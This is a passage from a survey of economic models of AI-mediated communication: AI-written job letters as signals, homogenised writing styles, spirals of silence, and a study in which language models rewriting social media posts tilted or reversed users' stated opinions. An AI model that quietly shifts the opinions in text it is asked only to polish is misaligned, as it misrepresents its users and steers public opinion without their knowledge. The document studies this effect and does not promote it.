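The effect changed sign between groups. For senders from English-speaking countries, the estimated covariance was −0.034, and ChatGPT increased squared errors by about 18%. For senders from other countries, the covariance was +0.056, and ChatGPT reduced squared errors by about 16%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know a field also know its English terms, so they can steer ChatGPT better than novices who know little of either.

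This supports the theory, though not on every measure. The evaluators' uncertainty did not differ clearly between the two groups. ChatGPT also improved ratings less for senders from non-English-speaking countries, although the model predicts the opposite. Today's chatbots need far less steering than the 2023 version, which may have reduced experts' advantage.

### When the firm gains and its workers lose

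In the applicant example, the employer loses the most from AI and has no control over it. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) shows that an employer that runs the mediator itself can gain while the staff who communicate through it lose.

In a hypothetical example, two regional managers have to adjust their plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for expansion or contraction, and each privately wants a stronger or milder response than headquarters does. Headquarters has a forecast of how big the adjustment should be. An AI assistant publishes some or all of the forecast, collects a report from each manager and passes the reports on unchanged. The managers then act, and each loses by departing from their own preferred plan and by failing to coordinate with the other.

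Headquarters wants a manager to choose θhX, while the manager would prefer (θh + βT)X. X is +1 for expansion and −1 for contraction, T is +1 for a keen manager and −1 for a mild one, and θ is the forecast. h sets how much the forecast matters, and β sets how much the disagreement matters. The weight on coordination is γ, between 0 and 1.

A mild manager may be tempted to claim to be keen, because the other manager moves only part of the way towards a colleague's target, and exaggerating the target can bring them closer to the real one. If the forecast is small, the lie moves the other manager too far, and the mild manager does not benefit. The mild manager benefits if the expected forecast is above (1 + γ)β/h. When the assistant announces a large forecast, the managers therefore stop believing each other about how far they want to go, although they still report the direction truthfully.

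The managers now know more about the project and less about each other's preferences. Everyone benefits from the better forecast, but the managers value knowing each other's preferences more than headquarters does, because a colleague who knows what a manager wants will partly accommodate it. Headquarters does not want private preferences accommodated.

Sinchaisri and Wang give an example in which h and β are 1, γ is 0.2, managers are equally likely to be keen or mild, and the forecast lies between 1.01 and 1.35. Headquarters does best by blurring forecasts between about 1.10 and 1.30 and announcing all others exactly. Their formulas imply that, compared with the managers talking directly without a forecast, this lowers headquarters' expected loss by about 0.2% and raises each manager's by about 0.9%. The effects are tiny, but total welfare falls if a unit of loss counts the same for everyone.

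The conflict can be larger if a manager may want to move in the opposite direction from headquarters. In one such case, with γ at 0.9, a tailored policy reduces the firm's loss by about 4.9% compared with publishing the whole forecast, but increases the managers' average loss by about 3.7%. If the managers agree with headquarters on direction and γ is at least 0.41, publishing everything is best and all of them gain.

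A veto would help the managers. In the range of policies that Sinchaisri and Wang examine, headquarters would blur more of the forecast until the managers accepted the assistant, and could still be better off.

In this model, the managers learn less about each other because of what the assistant tells them before they write. The assistant does not polish their messages, and Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between with the same information could do its job.

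### Would labels solve the problem?

Telling readers when AI has helped may not solve the problem these models describe. The evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment knew, and they still became less sure of their judgements. An employer can't tell from a label how well an applicant would have written without help.

Labels may do more for people who write without AI. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two field experiments with cover letters and found that recruiters who learned of AI use placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. This would preserve some of the signal in a good letter, but it also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it.

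Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model creators' temptation to hide their use of AI on a platform that requires them to label AI content but catches only some who don't. Viewers value labelled content less, and they penalise creators further if the platform exposes them for not labelling. The rule benefits the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both intermediate. If AI is poor, the rule mostly discourages its use but doesn't improve content. If AI is very good, the rule suppresses good work. Creators as a group lose from the rule even when the platform gains.

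The effect of perfect labels depends on whether the AI output is valuable in itself. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early-career workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own, and a watermark that would always expose it. If the output is useless in itself, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from AI as long as employers can still tell workers apart, so a watermark that removed AI from essays would not make students worse off. But if the output is valuable and AI is cheap enough, everyone is better off with AI, and a watermark could reduce that gain.

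### Tests, higher standards and other signals

Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds that a long enough trial always works, because weak applicants would then find it not worth the effort to pass themselves off as strong. A shorter trial can backfire, because the company that sells the AI may respond by changing its product and prices.

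In Vaccari's example, 95% of applicants are strong. With no trials, the AI company earns most by selling to strong applicants, who use the tool to produce work that weak applicants cannot match, so the employer learns everyone's ability. If a rule makes the employer offer trials at 90% of the length that would be enough on its own to tell strong applicants from weak ones, strong applicants need less written work to stand out. The company then earns more by helping weak applicants keep up, so everyone looks the same and the employer learns nothing. The example is constructed and has only one AI company, and an employer who foresaw the result would not choose longer trials.

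The employer in the interview example can also raise the standard. When AI cuts the time per page to 1 hour for strong applicants and 1.5 for weak ones, the employer can ask for eight pages instead of three. Weak applicants would again need 12 hours and would not bother, so the employer would learn exactly as much as before. But strong applicants would need 8 hours, 2 more than before AI, even though each page takes them half as long.

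AI can make it harder for strong applicants to stand out because the effort required depends on the ratio of their time per page to that of weak applicants. Before AI, a strong applicant needed half as long per page as a weak one, and now needs two-thirds as long. Vaccari proves that a profitable AI tool can lower welfare in this way even when readers still learn everything. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find a similar effect, in which the most able workers work harder than they did before AI unless AI is very cheap.

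Readers can also turn to other signals. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment said they would pay 6–9% more for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that employers on a freelancing site gave more weight to work histories after an AI letter-writing tool became available. Some substitutes take only a minute. The landlord could ask each tenant to hold up a thermometer on a video call, and a tenant in a warm flat would find it hard to fake a low reading.

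Among other substitutes for the cover letter, interviews take up both sides' time, and relying on work history is unfair to first-time job applicants, who have none. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that employers may fall back on demographic traits, as some did after US reforms removed criminal records from job applications. If nothing fully replaces the letter, able applicants lose most. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates hiring when written applications no longer reveal ability, and finds that employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

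## Models in which one AI makes many writers alike or tilts them together

When many people write with the same AI, it can change the range of opinions they express, the average opinion, or both. Suppose five tenants would rate a plan for their building at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. An AI that moves each written opinion halfway towards 50 turns these into 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average is still 50, but the tenants sound more alike, which is homogenisation. An AI that adds 5 to every rating keeps the differences between tenants but tilts them all the same way. An AI that moves every rating halfway towards 80 both narrows the differences and raises the average to 65.

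### Why writers may conform too much

Thejaswi and two colleagues model homogenisation of style. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent a style as a list of frequencies, such as how often someone uses certain words or sentence patterns. Writer i prefers the style rᵢ, and the AI has a fixed style q. Each writer chooses how far to move towards the AI and ends up with the style

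aᵢ = q + σᵢ(rᵢ − q)

Here σᵢ is the share of their distance from the AI's style that the writer keeps. A writer with σᵢ = 1 ignores the AI, and one with σᵢ = 0 sounds exactly like it. The writer's payoff is

Uᵢ = −(b/2)|aᵢ − q|² − (c/2)|aᵢ − rᵢ|² + (θ/2) × the average of |aᵢ − aⱼ|² over all other writers j

The vertical bars measure the distance between two styles. Here b is the reward for sounding clear and polished, which a writer gets by being close to the AI's style, c is the loss from giving up one's own style, and θ is the value of standing out from other writers.

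In the simplest case, b, c and θ are the same for everyone, and all writers start at the same distance d from the AI's style. They also differ from it in unrelated ways, so that one might use more slang and another longer sentences. If b is greater than θ, a writer who thinks only of their own payoff keeps

σ = c / (b + c − θ)

The share that would maximise the writers' total welfare is

σ = c / (b + c − 2θ)

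provided that b is greater than 2θ. The second formula has 2θ because one writer's distinctiveness also makes everyone else stand out more. Each of the others gains only a little from it, but together they gain as much as the writer does.

If b = 3, c = 2 and θ = 1, writers keep 2/4, or half, of their distance from the AI's style, although 2/3 would be best for them as a group. Average welfare, in units of d²/2, is

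(2θ − b)σ² − c(1 − σ)²

This comes to −3/4 when writers choose for themselves and −2/3 at the optimum, so the loss is 1/12.

That loss is relative to the best possible use of the AI rather than to having no AI. Welfare without AI is the value of the formula at σ = 1, if everyone would then keep their own style and readers would reward polish just as much. The table compares three cases, all with c = 2.

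| b | θ | Share kept by choice | Best share | Welfare without AI | Welfare by choice | Best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | −3 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |

When nobody cares about standing out, conformity is harmless standardisation. In the middle row, writers conform too much but are still better off than without AI. In the last row, AI leaves them worse off. With c = 2 and θ = 1, the formulas put welfare below the no-AI benchmark when b is between 1 and about 2.56.

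Writers can't protect themselves by refusing to conform. In the last row, a lone holdout's welfare would fall from 0 to −0.56, because everyone else has moved towards the same style, leaving less variety to stand out from. The benchmark argument fails here because one person's writing affects other people's welfare.

Thejaswi and colleagues define the price of monoculture as the variety at the optimum divided by the variety that writers choose. They measure variety by squared distances, so the price in the middle row is (2/3)² ÷ (1/2)², or about 1.8. The price has no upper limit in general, because writers may care a great deal about standing out and very little about keeping their own style. Because it measures lost variety, a high price does not necessarily mean a large loss of welfare.

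The result also depends on how writers differ from the AI. Suppose two writers both use more slang than it does, one a little more and the other a lot more. If the first drops their slang, the second stands out more and so benefits from the first writer's conformity. Thejaswi and colleagues show that one writer's conformity can't benefit the other if they differ from the AI in unrelated or opposite directions.

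They also point out that the loss would be larger if readers value variety, since the formula counts only writers. But readers may save effort when everyone writes in a familiar style, which the formula also omits. Nobody has yet estimated b, c and θ from real writing, so it is unclear which row of the table is most realistic.

### When correcting the AI is too much trouble

People may also accept an AI's style because changing it takes work. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model users who know exactly what they want to write. The AI has information about the distribution of preferences in the population but not about what any particular user wants. Without instructions, it produces text that matches the average preference. A user can accept that text, spend effort on prompts and edits to bring it closer to what they want, or write alone, which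 takes a fixed amount of effort.

The user adds the squared gap between the text and their preference to the effort required, and chooses the option with the lowest total. Telling the AI what they want more precisely takes more effort, and perfect precision would take infinite effort. For example, suppose preferences follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each unit of information given to the AI adds 1 to the total, and writing alone adds 1.2. The formulas then give these results.

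| User's preference | Choice | Average text | Remaining gap, squared | Effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Correct the AI | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Write alone | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The AI changes the first user's text the most, although that user's preference is the closest to average. Castro and colleagues find that, in general, the people whose texts end up furthest from their preferences are those just ordinary enough to put up with the default.

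If everyone uses the AI, their texts always vary less than their preferences do. But by the benchmark argument, this does not make users worse off than they would be without AI, as long as they can still write alone. Homogenisation does harm in this setting only if other people value the lost variety, or if writing alone gets harder, for example because people lose practice.

Variety may fall further if developers train the next AI on these texts. A narrower AI is harder to steer towards an unusual preference, so more users accept the default. This resembles model collapse but happens even though the AI makes no mistakes. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone must use the AI and every preference is within a certain distance of the average, all texts eventually become identical.

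The option of writing alone prevents this. When the AI's output becomes too narrow, people with unusual preferences stop using it, and the texts they write alone bring variety back into the training data. In simulations, the AI then improves enough that they return, and the cycle repeats. Developers could also add human writing to the training data, but texts from unusual users preserve more variety than texts from typical ones. When texts from the most unusual users made up 1% of the training data, the variance of the AI-assisted texts settled at 0.57, compared with 1 for people's preferences. When texts from typical users made up 50%, it settled at only 0.05.

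Castro and colleagues also consider an AI whose default is tilted to one side. A small tilt hardly changes users' total welfare, since it moves the default closer to about half of them and further from the rest, but it shifts what they write. People who accept the default take on the whole tilt, while those who correct the AI remove part of it, so the average text never tilts more than the AI does. This limit assumes that users' preferences are fixed, and it can fail if people change their minds in response to what they read.

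### A test of tilt in rewritten posts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* first tests whether real language models tilt the opinions in texts they rewrite. The researchers gave nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They asked the models either to improve an existing social media post or to turn an argument into one, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

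For each topic, a set of five classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The tilt is the AI version's score minus the original's. The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, since a user would probably notice them. Even so, every model tilted posts on most topics. When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Llama 3.1 8B turned one wry remark about being called ugly for wanting a better world into a proud declaration of feminism, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

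The rewrites that switched sides were also lopsided, as these examples show.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | Under 1% | 19% | Under 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | Under 1% |
| Gun control | 32% | Under 1% | 21% | Under 1% |
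| Death penalty | Under 1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

Some of these changes look like missed jokes. One person sent the United Nations a sarcastic post about ice cracking in summer, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B turned it into an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only proprietary model in the test, and its rewrites switched sides much less often on most topics, so the tilt may be weaker in better models.

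Only classifiers scored the rewritten posts, and they make mistakes. On feminism, they were right about 82% of the time for human-written posts. They might also mistake a more upbeat tone for a more favourable opinion, though that would not explain why rewriting turned posts in favour of the death penalty against it. As a further check, the researchers told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions.

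The tilt can also come from the instructions that a platform gives its AI. The researchers recreated a feature on the social network X in which its chatbot, Grok, explains a post to readers. They used 39 posts from 2016 on each side of the abortion debate. Grok's explanations backed the post's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion. One of X's four guidelines, to give insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", seems to be responsible, since there was no clear difference when the researchers removed it. Another AI classified the explanations.

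### How a network can amplify a tilt

The second half of the paper asks what happens when people respond to one another's rewritten posts. It extends a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Person i starts with an opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1. In each round they combine it with the opinions they see around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t), summed over j

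Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their starting opinion, and Wᵢⱼ is how much person j influences person i. In the original model, yⱼ(t) is simply person j's current opinion. In the extended model, it is the opinion in person j's post after the AI has rewritten it:

yⱼ(t) = m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m)ν

The AI pulls all opinions towards ν, more strongly when m is smaller. In effect, everyone gains an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

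Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.75 and ν is 0.9. The AI rewrites each post from 0.5 to 0.6, which is a tilt of 0.1. People combine what they read with their starting opinion and move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. In the next round, the AI rewrites 0.58 as 0.66, and people move to about 0.63. Opinions eventually settle at 0.70, a shift of 0.2, which is twice the original tilt.

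If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the general formula is

long-run shift in the average = tilt × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The network amplifies the tilt when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the long-run shift would be 0.08, less than the original tilt. The average never moves past ν, so the shift can be modest even when it is many times larger than a small original tilt.

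The researchers then ran simulations on real networks, mainly a sample of Twitter with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rewrites, and had the AI edit only some users' posts. When 60% of users had their posts edited, the average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the AI's tilt, by up to 8.9 times the average tilt that the AI would give people's starting opinions. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn and the AI favoured a side that was only slightly in the minority. Results were similar on networks from Facebook and Google Plus.

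The starting opinions, the stubbornness and the way people influence one another were all assumptions, so the 8.9 is not a forecast. The simulations also used a model that switches sides more often than GPT-5.6 Luna on most topics. The simulated people take every post at face value. Someone who knew that an AI had turned 0.5 into 0.6 could work backwards to 0.5, and the tilt would not spread, but real readers usually don't know which posts an AI has edited, or how.

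### When either change lowers welfare

The collective-opinion paper doesn't define welfare, and a shift in opinion can be good or bad. Suppose 100 tenants vote on a new lobby. Without AI, 45 expect to gain £20 each and 55 expect to lose £20 each, so they vote it down. Now suppose tilted messages persuade six opponents to support the plan, and it passes by 51 votes to 49. If those six would in fact lose £20 each, total welfare falls by £200. If they had been mistaken and would gain £20 each, it rises by £40. Some people may also object to being steered, even towards the truth.

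Homogenisation lowers welfare when it removes variety that someone would have found useful. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models producers who use the same AI and compete for the same audience. In one example, two writers each choose between a topic worth 3 to readers and one worth 2. If both choose the same topic, they split its value, and readers gain nothing from the second text. If both always choose the topic worth 3, total welfare is 3 and nobody covers the topic worth 2.

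Competition gives the writers a reason to differ. Each does best by choosing the better topic 80% of the time, which raises expected welfare to 3.6. If they still chose independently but aimed to maximize total welfare, they would choose the better topic 60% of the time and expected welfare would be 3.8. Raghavan proves that variety always increases with more competitors but never exceeds the social optimum, because a writer who moves to a crowded topic ignores the loss to the others.

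This applies only where similarity hurts the producer, as it may when two novelists use the same plot and lose sales. Two tenants with the same complaint don't compete in that way, and their landlord may even find matching letters easier to deal with.

### Competing models, personal models and common standards

Competition between AI companies could also preserve variety. In Raghavan's tests with a word game that rewards unusual answers, switching to a different model changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt. So a model that does worse on its own can still attract users if its answers differ. He concludes that homogenisation is unlikely to last in competitive markets. But competition may do less to prevent a common tilt. In the rewriting test, the model families mostly tilted posts in similar directions, perhaps because their training data overlap, so users who switched between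 them might still push opinion the same way.

A personal AI that learns from its user's writing keeps more variety than a shared one. In one version of Thejaswi and colleagues' model, writers always move a fixed share of the way towards a personal AI. If that share is half, and the AI learns two-thirds from its user and one-third from everyone, the final variety is 2.25 times as high as with a single shared AI. If the AI learns only from its user, the writer keeps their whole style. But such an AI doesn't help someone who wants to sound more like everyone else, and this version of the model doesn't show whether writers would be better off.

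It does show that homogenisation and tilt can need different remedies. If a shared AI keeps learning equally from all its users, and they all conform to the same degree, its style moves to the average of their preferred styles. Any tilt in its original style disappears, but the users' writing remains as similar as before. This assumes that the developer adds no new tilt during training.

Making an AI easier to correct can reduce both problems. In Castro and colleagues' model, both disappear as the effort of correction approaches zero. Smaller improvements may reduce variety, though, by attracting people who used to write alone. In the example with three users, reducing the effort of correction by 20% leads the user with a preference of 3 to switch to the AI. That user's texts then average 2.61 instead of 3. Both that user and the one who was already correcting the AI are better off, but readers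 who valued the most unusual texts are worse off.

A common standard can be worth some lost variety. If forty tenants use the same layout to report faults, the landlord can compare the reports quickly and is less likely to miss the tenant who has no heating. The tenants can share a layout without agreeing about anything. But the AIs in the rewriting test changed people's opinions as well as their style, and posts about gun control can be made easier to read without making their opinions more alike.

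## Models in which people stop speaking

The simulated Twitter users kept posting no matter what the AI did to their words, but real people can choose to say nothing. A tenant may not post a furious complaint about the broken lift if they know the AI on the residents' forum will turn it into a cheerful reminder.

No published model appears to cover exactly the case in which generative AI changes people's messages and some people stop speaking as a result, though a few come close. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, the forum empties only because people find a chatbot more useful, and the loss that Baumann and colleagues prove comes from model collapse. The managers in Sinchaisri and Wang's model communicate through an AI assistant, but they keep sending reports even when they hide their preferences. Publishing a forecast before the managers report can prevent them from reporting truthfully,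 even about local conditions. The assistant can sometimes restore truthful reporting by withholding the forecast until they have reported.

Most models in which people stop speaking do not include AI. One recent model includes a filter that removes toxic posts, and another includes a recommender that chooses what each user sees, but neither system rewrites messages.

### The spiral of silence

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. She argued that people fear isolation and constantly monitor, mostly without noticing, which opinions around them seem to be gaining support. People who believe they are in the majority speak up, while those who feel outnumbered hold back, especially on morally charged subjects. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so others who share it fall silent too. So an opinion can come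 to dominate in public even though most people privately disagree with it.

In *Silence and Noise* (2026), 11 of 20 participants said that fear of judgement or isolation influences what they post.

### The silence game

Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, turn the theory into a game. Two groups hold opposite opinions, which never change, and each person either speaks or stays silent. Speaking has a cost, c, such as the effort of typing a reply. A person looks at everyone they notice and speaks if

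share who agree and speak − share who disagree and speak > c

Silent people count for neither side. Members of a group all see almost the same thing, so in a stable outcome either all of them speak or none do.

Let f be the fraction of the people someone notices who hold the same opinion as that person, whether or not they voice it. If both groups speak, the condition becomes f − (1 − f) > c, or f > (1 + c)/2. If the other group is silent, the condition is only f > c.

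For example, 80 tenants might want to allow dogs in their building and 20 might not, with everyone noticing everyone else and c at 0.1. A tenant in the minority has 19 allies among 99 neighbours, so f is 0.19. That is far below the 0.55 they would need to speak while the majority is speaking, but it is enough if the majority is silent. The game therefore has three stable outcomes: nobody speaks, only the majority speaks, or only the minority speaks. The last can happen if the minority starts first, because a dog lover who thought of speaking up would then hear 20 opponents and no allies.

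Both groups can speak if people mostly notice those who agree with them. For example, if tenants give someone on the other side a tenth as much attention as someone on their own side, f rises to 0.70 for the minority and 0.98 for the majority. This does not help a very small group. With only two dissenters, f would be 0.09 for each, and they would stay silent even if nobody contradicted them.

The game doesn't include an AI, but a simple adaptation shows what one could do. In the building where the minority's f is 0.70, an AI might rewrite some of the minority's posts so that they seem to support dogs and count for the other side. Once the AI reverses more than about 22% of the minority's posts, the rest of the minority no longer hears enough support and falls silent. That rate is plausible, since GPT-5.6 Luna reversed posts against gun control about that often in the rewriting test. But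 people who noticed would probably stop using the tool if they could.

In Gaisbauer and colleagues' model, people also learn from experience, speaking more often when speaking has gone well. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (Castillo and Cozzo, 2025) places these learners in a more realistic network, where people befriend those who share their opinions and also friends of friends. Social media platforms encourage people to befriend friends of friends by suggesting mutual contacts. A moderate amount of this helps a minority speak because its members hear more from one another, but too much entrenches the majority.

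Castillo and Cozzo also find that silence can outlast its cause. A group may stay quiet even after conditions return to what they were when it used to speak, because the first person to break the silence faces the drawbacks of speaking and hears no support. If the same is true of real groups, switching off an AI that had silenced one might not get its members to speak again.

People who feel outnumbered may misstate their opinions instead of going silent. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who want likes and may post an opinion they do not hold to get them, though they give likes only to posts they agree with. Because these people still post, a researcher who counted posts would find no drop.

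### How a neutral filter can silence a minority

The silence game predicts who speaks but leaves out what listeners gain, so it cannot show whether society is worse off. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) includes readers in its model. The mediator is a filter that removes toxic posts, whichever side they support. The filter can lead people to stop posting, but only those whose posts it would have let through.

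Each user belongs to a majority or a minority and writes either civil or toxic posts. Readers dislike toxic posts, but they also dislike posts from the other side, even civil ones. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much weight they give to the author's side rather than the tone. Users decide whether to post based on the likes and dislikes they expect and how much they enjoy posting.

Removing toxic posts leaves more attention for the rest, so each civil post reaches more readers. Most of the extra readers are allies if the author is in the majority, but opponents if the author is in the minority.

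Suppose a dislike hurts an author as much as a like pleases them. In Bao and Liu's formulas, a reader on the author's own side likes a civil post half the time and dislikes it a quarter of the time, which gives an average reaction of 1/4. The average from the other side is 1/4 − α. If λ is the share of readers on the author's side, the average reaction per reader is

1/4 − α(1 − λ)

With an 80–20 split and α at 0.5, this is 0.15 for the majority and −0.15 for the minority. Reaching more readers therefore encourages the majority and discourages the minority.

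The filter's effect depends on α and the sizes of the two groups. With a 60–40 split, the filter encourages civil posts from both groups if α is below 0.42 and discourages them from both if α is above 0.63. In between, the majority posts more and the minority posts less. With an 80–20 split, the filter discourages the minority if α is above 0.31, but never the majority.

The effect can be small. In the 80–20 example, if a fifth of all users are toxic, half of them on each side, removing every toxic post raises the share of readers that each remaining post reaches from 50% to 57%. Among civil users, the share who post rises from 53.8% to 54.3% in the majority and falls from 46.2% to 45.7% in the minority. These figures depend on how strongly people care about reactions compared with their own reasons for posting, a value that Bao and Liu assume rather than estimate.

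Bao and Liu prove that when both sides have equal numbers of toxic users, stricter filtering widens the gap in welfare between majority and minority readers, because more of the remaining posts suit the majority. They do not show that the filter lowers total welfare, and every reader benefits from seeing less abuse. They suggest that the widening gap could explain why people see political bias in filters that treat both sides alike.

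Showing posts mainly to readers on the author's own side would protect minority authors from hostile readers, but it would shrink their audience and could revive toxicity within each group. Platforms could instead ask readers to report toxicity separately from disagreement, though Bao and Liu warn that readers might then report opponents' civil posts as toxic.

### Why moderates may say nothing

In the silence game, people with few visible allies fall silent. *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2026) describes a process that silences people in the middle, even if they are the largest group.

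Each person in Sarkar and Hadfield's model decides whether to speak and how forcefully. Speaking is more rewarding when people on their own side use forceful language and less rewarding when the other side does. People with extreme opinions tend to speak forcefully, and moderates tend to stay silent. Sarkar and Hadfield call this "rational silence" because moderates correctly judge that speaking is not worth it for them.

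Onlookers then see more disagreement than there is. In a made-up town of 100 people, 10 rate a plan 0 out of 100, 20 rate it 25, 40 rate it 50, 20 rate it 75 and 10 rate it 100. The average rating is 50, and the average distance from it is 20 points. If the 40 people in the middle say nothing, the average of the ratings people voice is still 50, but the average distance from it rises to about 33 points, though nobody has changed their mind. Sarkar and Hadfield point out that this may mislead politicians who judge public opinion from social media and developers who train AI models on posts.

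Media companies and advocacy groups can make this worse. An organisation that wants to shift public opinion towards its position does best by making people believe the other side is more extreme than it is. The AI in the model is a recommender that shows each user content either from this kind of organisation or from one that only wants more people to take part, whichever keeps that user engaged. Users end up in separate communities. Those who stay silent tend to have moderate opinions but believe that others are extreme.

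### Silence under threat

People may also keep quiet because they fear punishment, which is called a chilling effect. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people and an authority, such as a government, an employer or a platform. Each person wants to express a certain amount of dissent, between 0 and 1, but can express less.

The authority punishes dissent above its tolerance, τ, but only if it notices. It notices dissent of strength a with probability

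ν + (1 − ν)a

Here ν is the level of surveillance. Stronger dissent is easier to notice.

How people respond depends on the form of the punishment. Suppose each unit of dissent is worth 2 to the person who expresses it, τ is 0.2 and ν is 0.5. If every offence carries the same punishment of 1, people who want to express between 0.2 and 0.6 units cut back to 0.2, while those who want to express more do so in full and risk punishment. If the punishment is instead 2 for each unit above the tolerance, people who want to express up to 0.6 do so, and those who want to express more cut back to 0.6.

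A punishment that is the same for all criticism therefore silences mild critics but not the most determined ones, which makes critics as a group look more extreme than they are. A punishment that increases with the severity of the criticism instead leads the strongest critics to tone down what they say.

Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, observing everything and threatening a severe enough punishment. It then never has to punish anybody, so a lack of punishments is no evidence that people feel free to speak.

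An authority that knows less about its population may reach a similar point gradually. In one simulation with 100,000 people, the authority made small random changes to its policy and kept those that left it better off. It first became more tolerant, until it allowed all dissent, because punishing most of the population was too great a burden. It then lowered its tolerance step by step while increasing surveillance and severity. The strongest dissenters reduced their dissent a little at a time to stay within the limit. The authority was less likely to reach this point, or took longer, when people were willing to withstand punishment early on.

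This model has no AI mediator, but an AI that reads every message would increase ν. In the example with a flat punishment, raising ν from 0.5 to 1 means that people whose desired dissent is between 0.6 and 0.7 also cut back. The model does not measure social welfare, because the authority counts all dissent as a loss, including criticism that would help other people.

### A compulsory AI and a silent minority

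In the following example, which is original to this report, an AI rewrites people's messages and people can stop speaking.

A residents' forum has 100 speakers, 80 with common views and 20 with unusual ones. Being heard is worth 10 to each speaker, and writing a post takes effort worth 6. All 100 speak and gain 4 each, for a total of 400.

The forum then makes everyone post through an AI, which cuts the effort of posting to 4. The AI expresses common views as well as the speakers could themselves, but it blurs unusual ones, so each minority post is worth 8 less to the person posting it. Majority speakers now gain 6 each. A minority speaker would put in 4 of effort for a post worth 2, so they stay silent. The speakers' total gain rises from 400 to 480, although each of the 20 who fell silent has lost 4.

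That total leaves out the readers. If each minority post was worth r to them, they lose 20r when the minority stops posting. Society loses overall if r is more than 4, because 20r is then more than the 80 that speakers gained. This assumes that majority posts are worth as much to readers as before.

The change in the speakers' total also depends on the size of the minority. With m minority speakers out of 100, the total changes by 2(100 − m) − 4m, or 200 − 6m. If more than a third of speakers are in the minority, speakers lose in total, even before counting readers' losses.

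Silence is also not the only sign of harm, as the table shows for an AI that blurs minority posts less.

| Value lost from each minority post | Minority speaker's gain | Does the minority speak? | Speakers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Yes | 580 |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | 500 |
| 8 | 0 | No | 480 |

Minority speakers are worse off than they would be without AI whenever the AI takes more than 2 from each post, but they keep speaking until it takes more than 6. Forum operators who checked only whether people were still posting would miss the loss in the second row.

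A more convenient AI could lead minority speakers to post again even if it blurred their posts just as much. If posting took effort worth only 1, each of them would gain 1 by posting, though they would still be worse off than with no AI.

Minority posts could also make readers worse off. Chitiva and Hernández (2026), in *Platform-Induced Coordination*, model users who want to follow their own preferences and respond to public opinion, but also to act like everyone else. The platform decides only who sees which post. Seeing a minority's posts tells readers more about public opinion, but it can also make conforming more burdensome, because readers adjust to authors whose preferences are far from their own. Chitiva and Hernández give examples in which hiding the minority's posts raises total welfare.

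The result holds only for small minorities, and only if users want to coordinate and do not infer anything from what the platform hides. Nobody in the model stops posting, so the minority's loss comes from omission rather than silencing.

### When the AI is optional

If the forum lets people choose whether to use the AI, the majority uses it and the minority writes unaided. Majority speakers gain 6 each and minority speakers gain 4 each, for a total of 560. Nobody stops speaking and readers lose nothing, as the benchmark argument implies.

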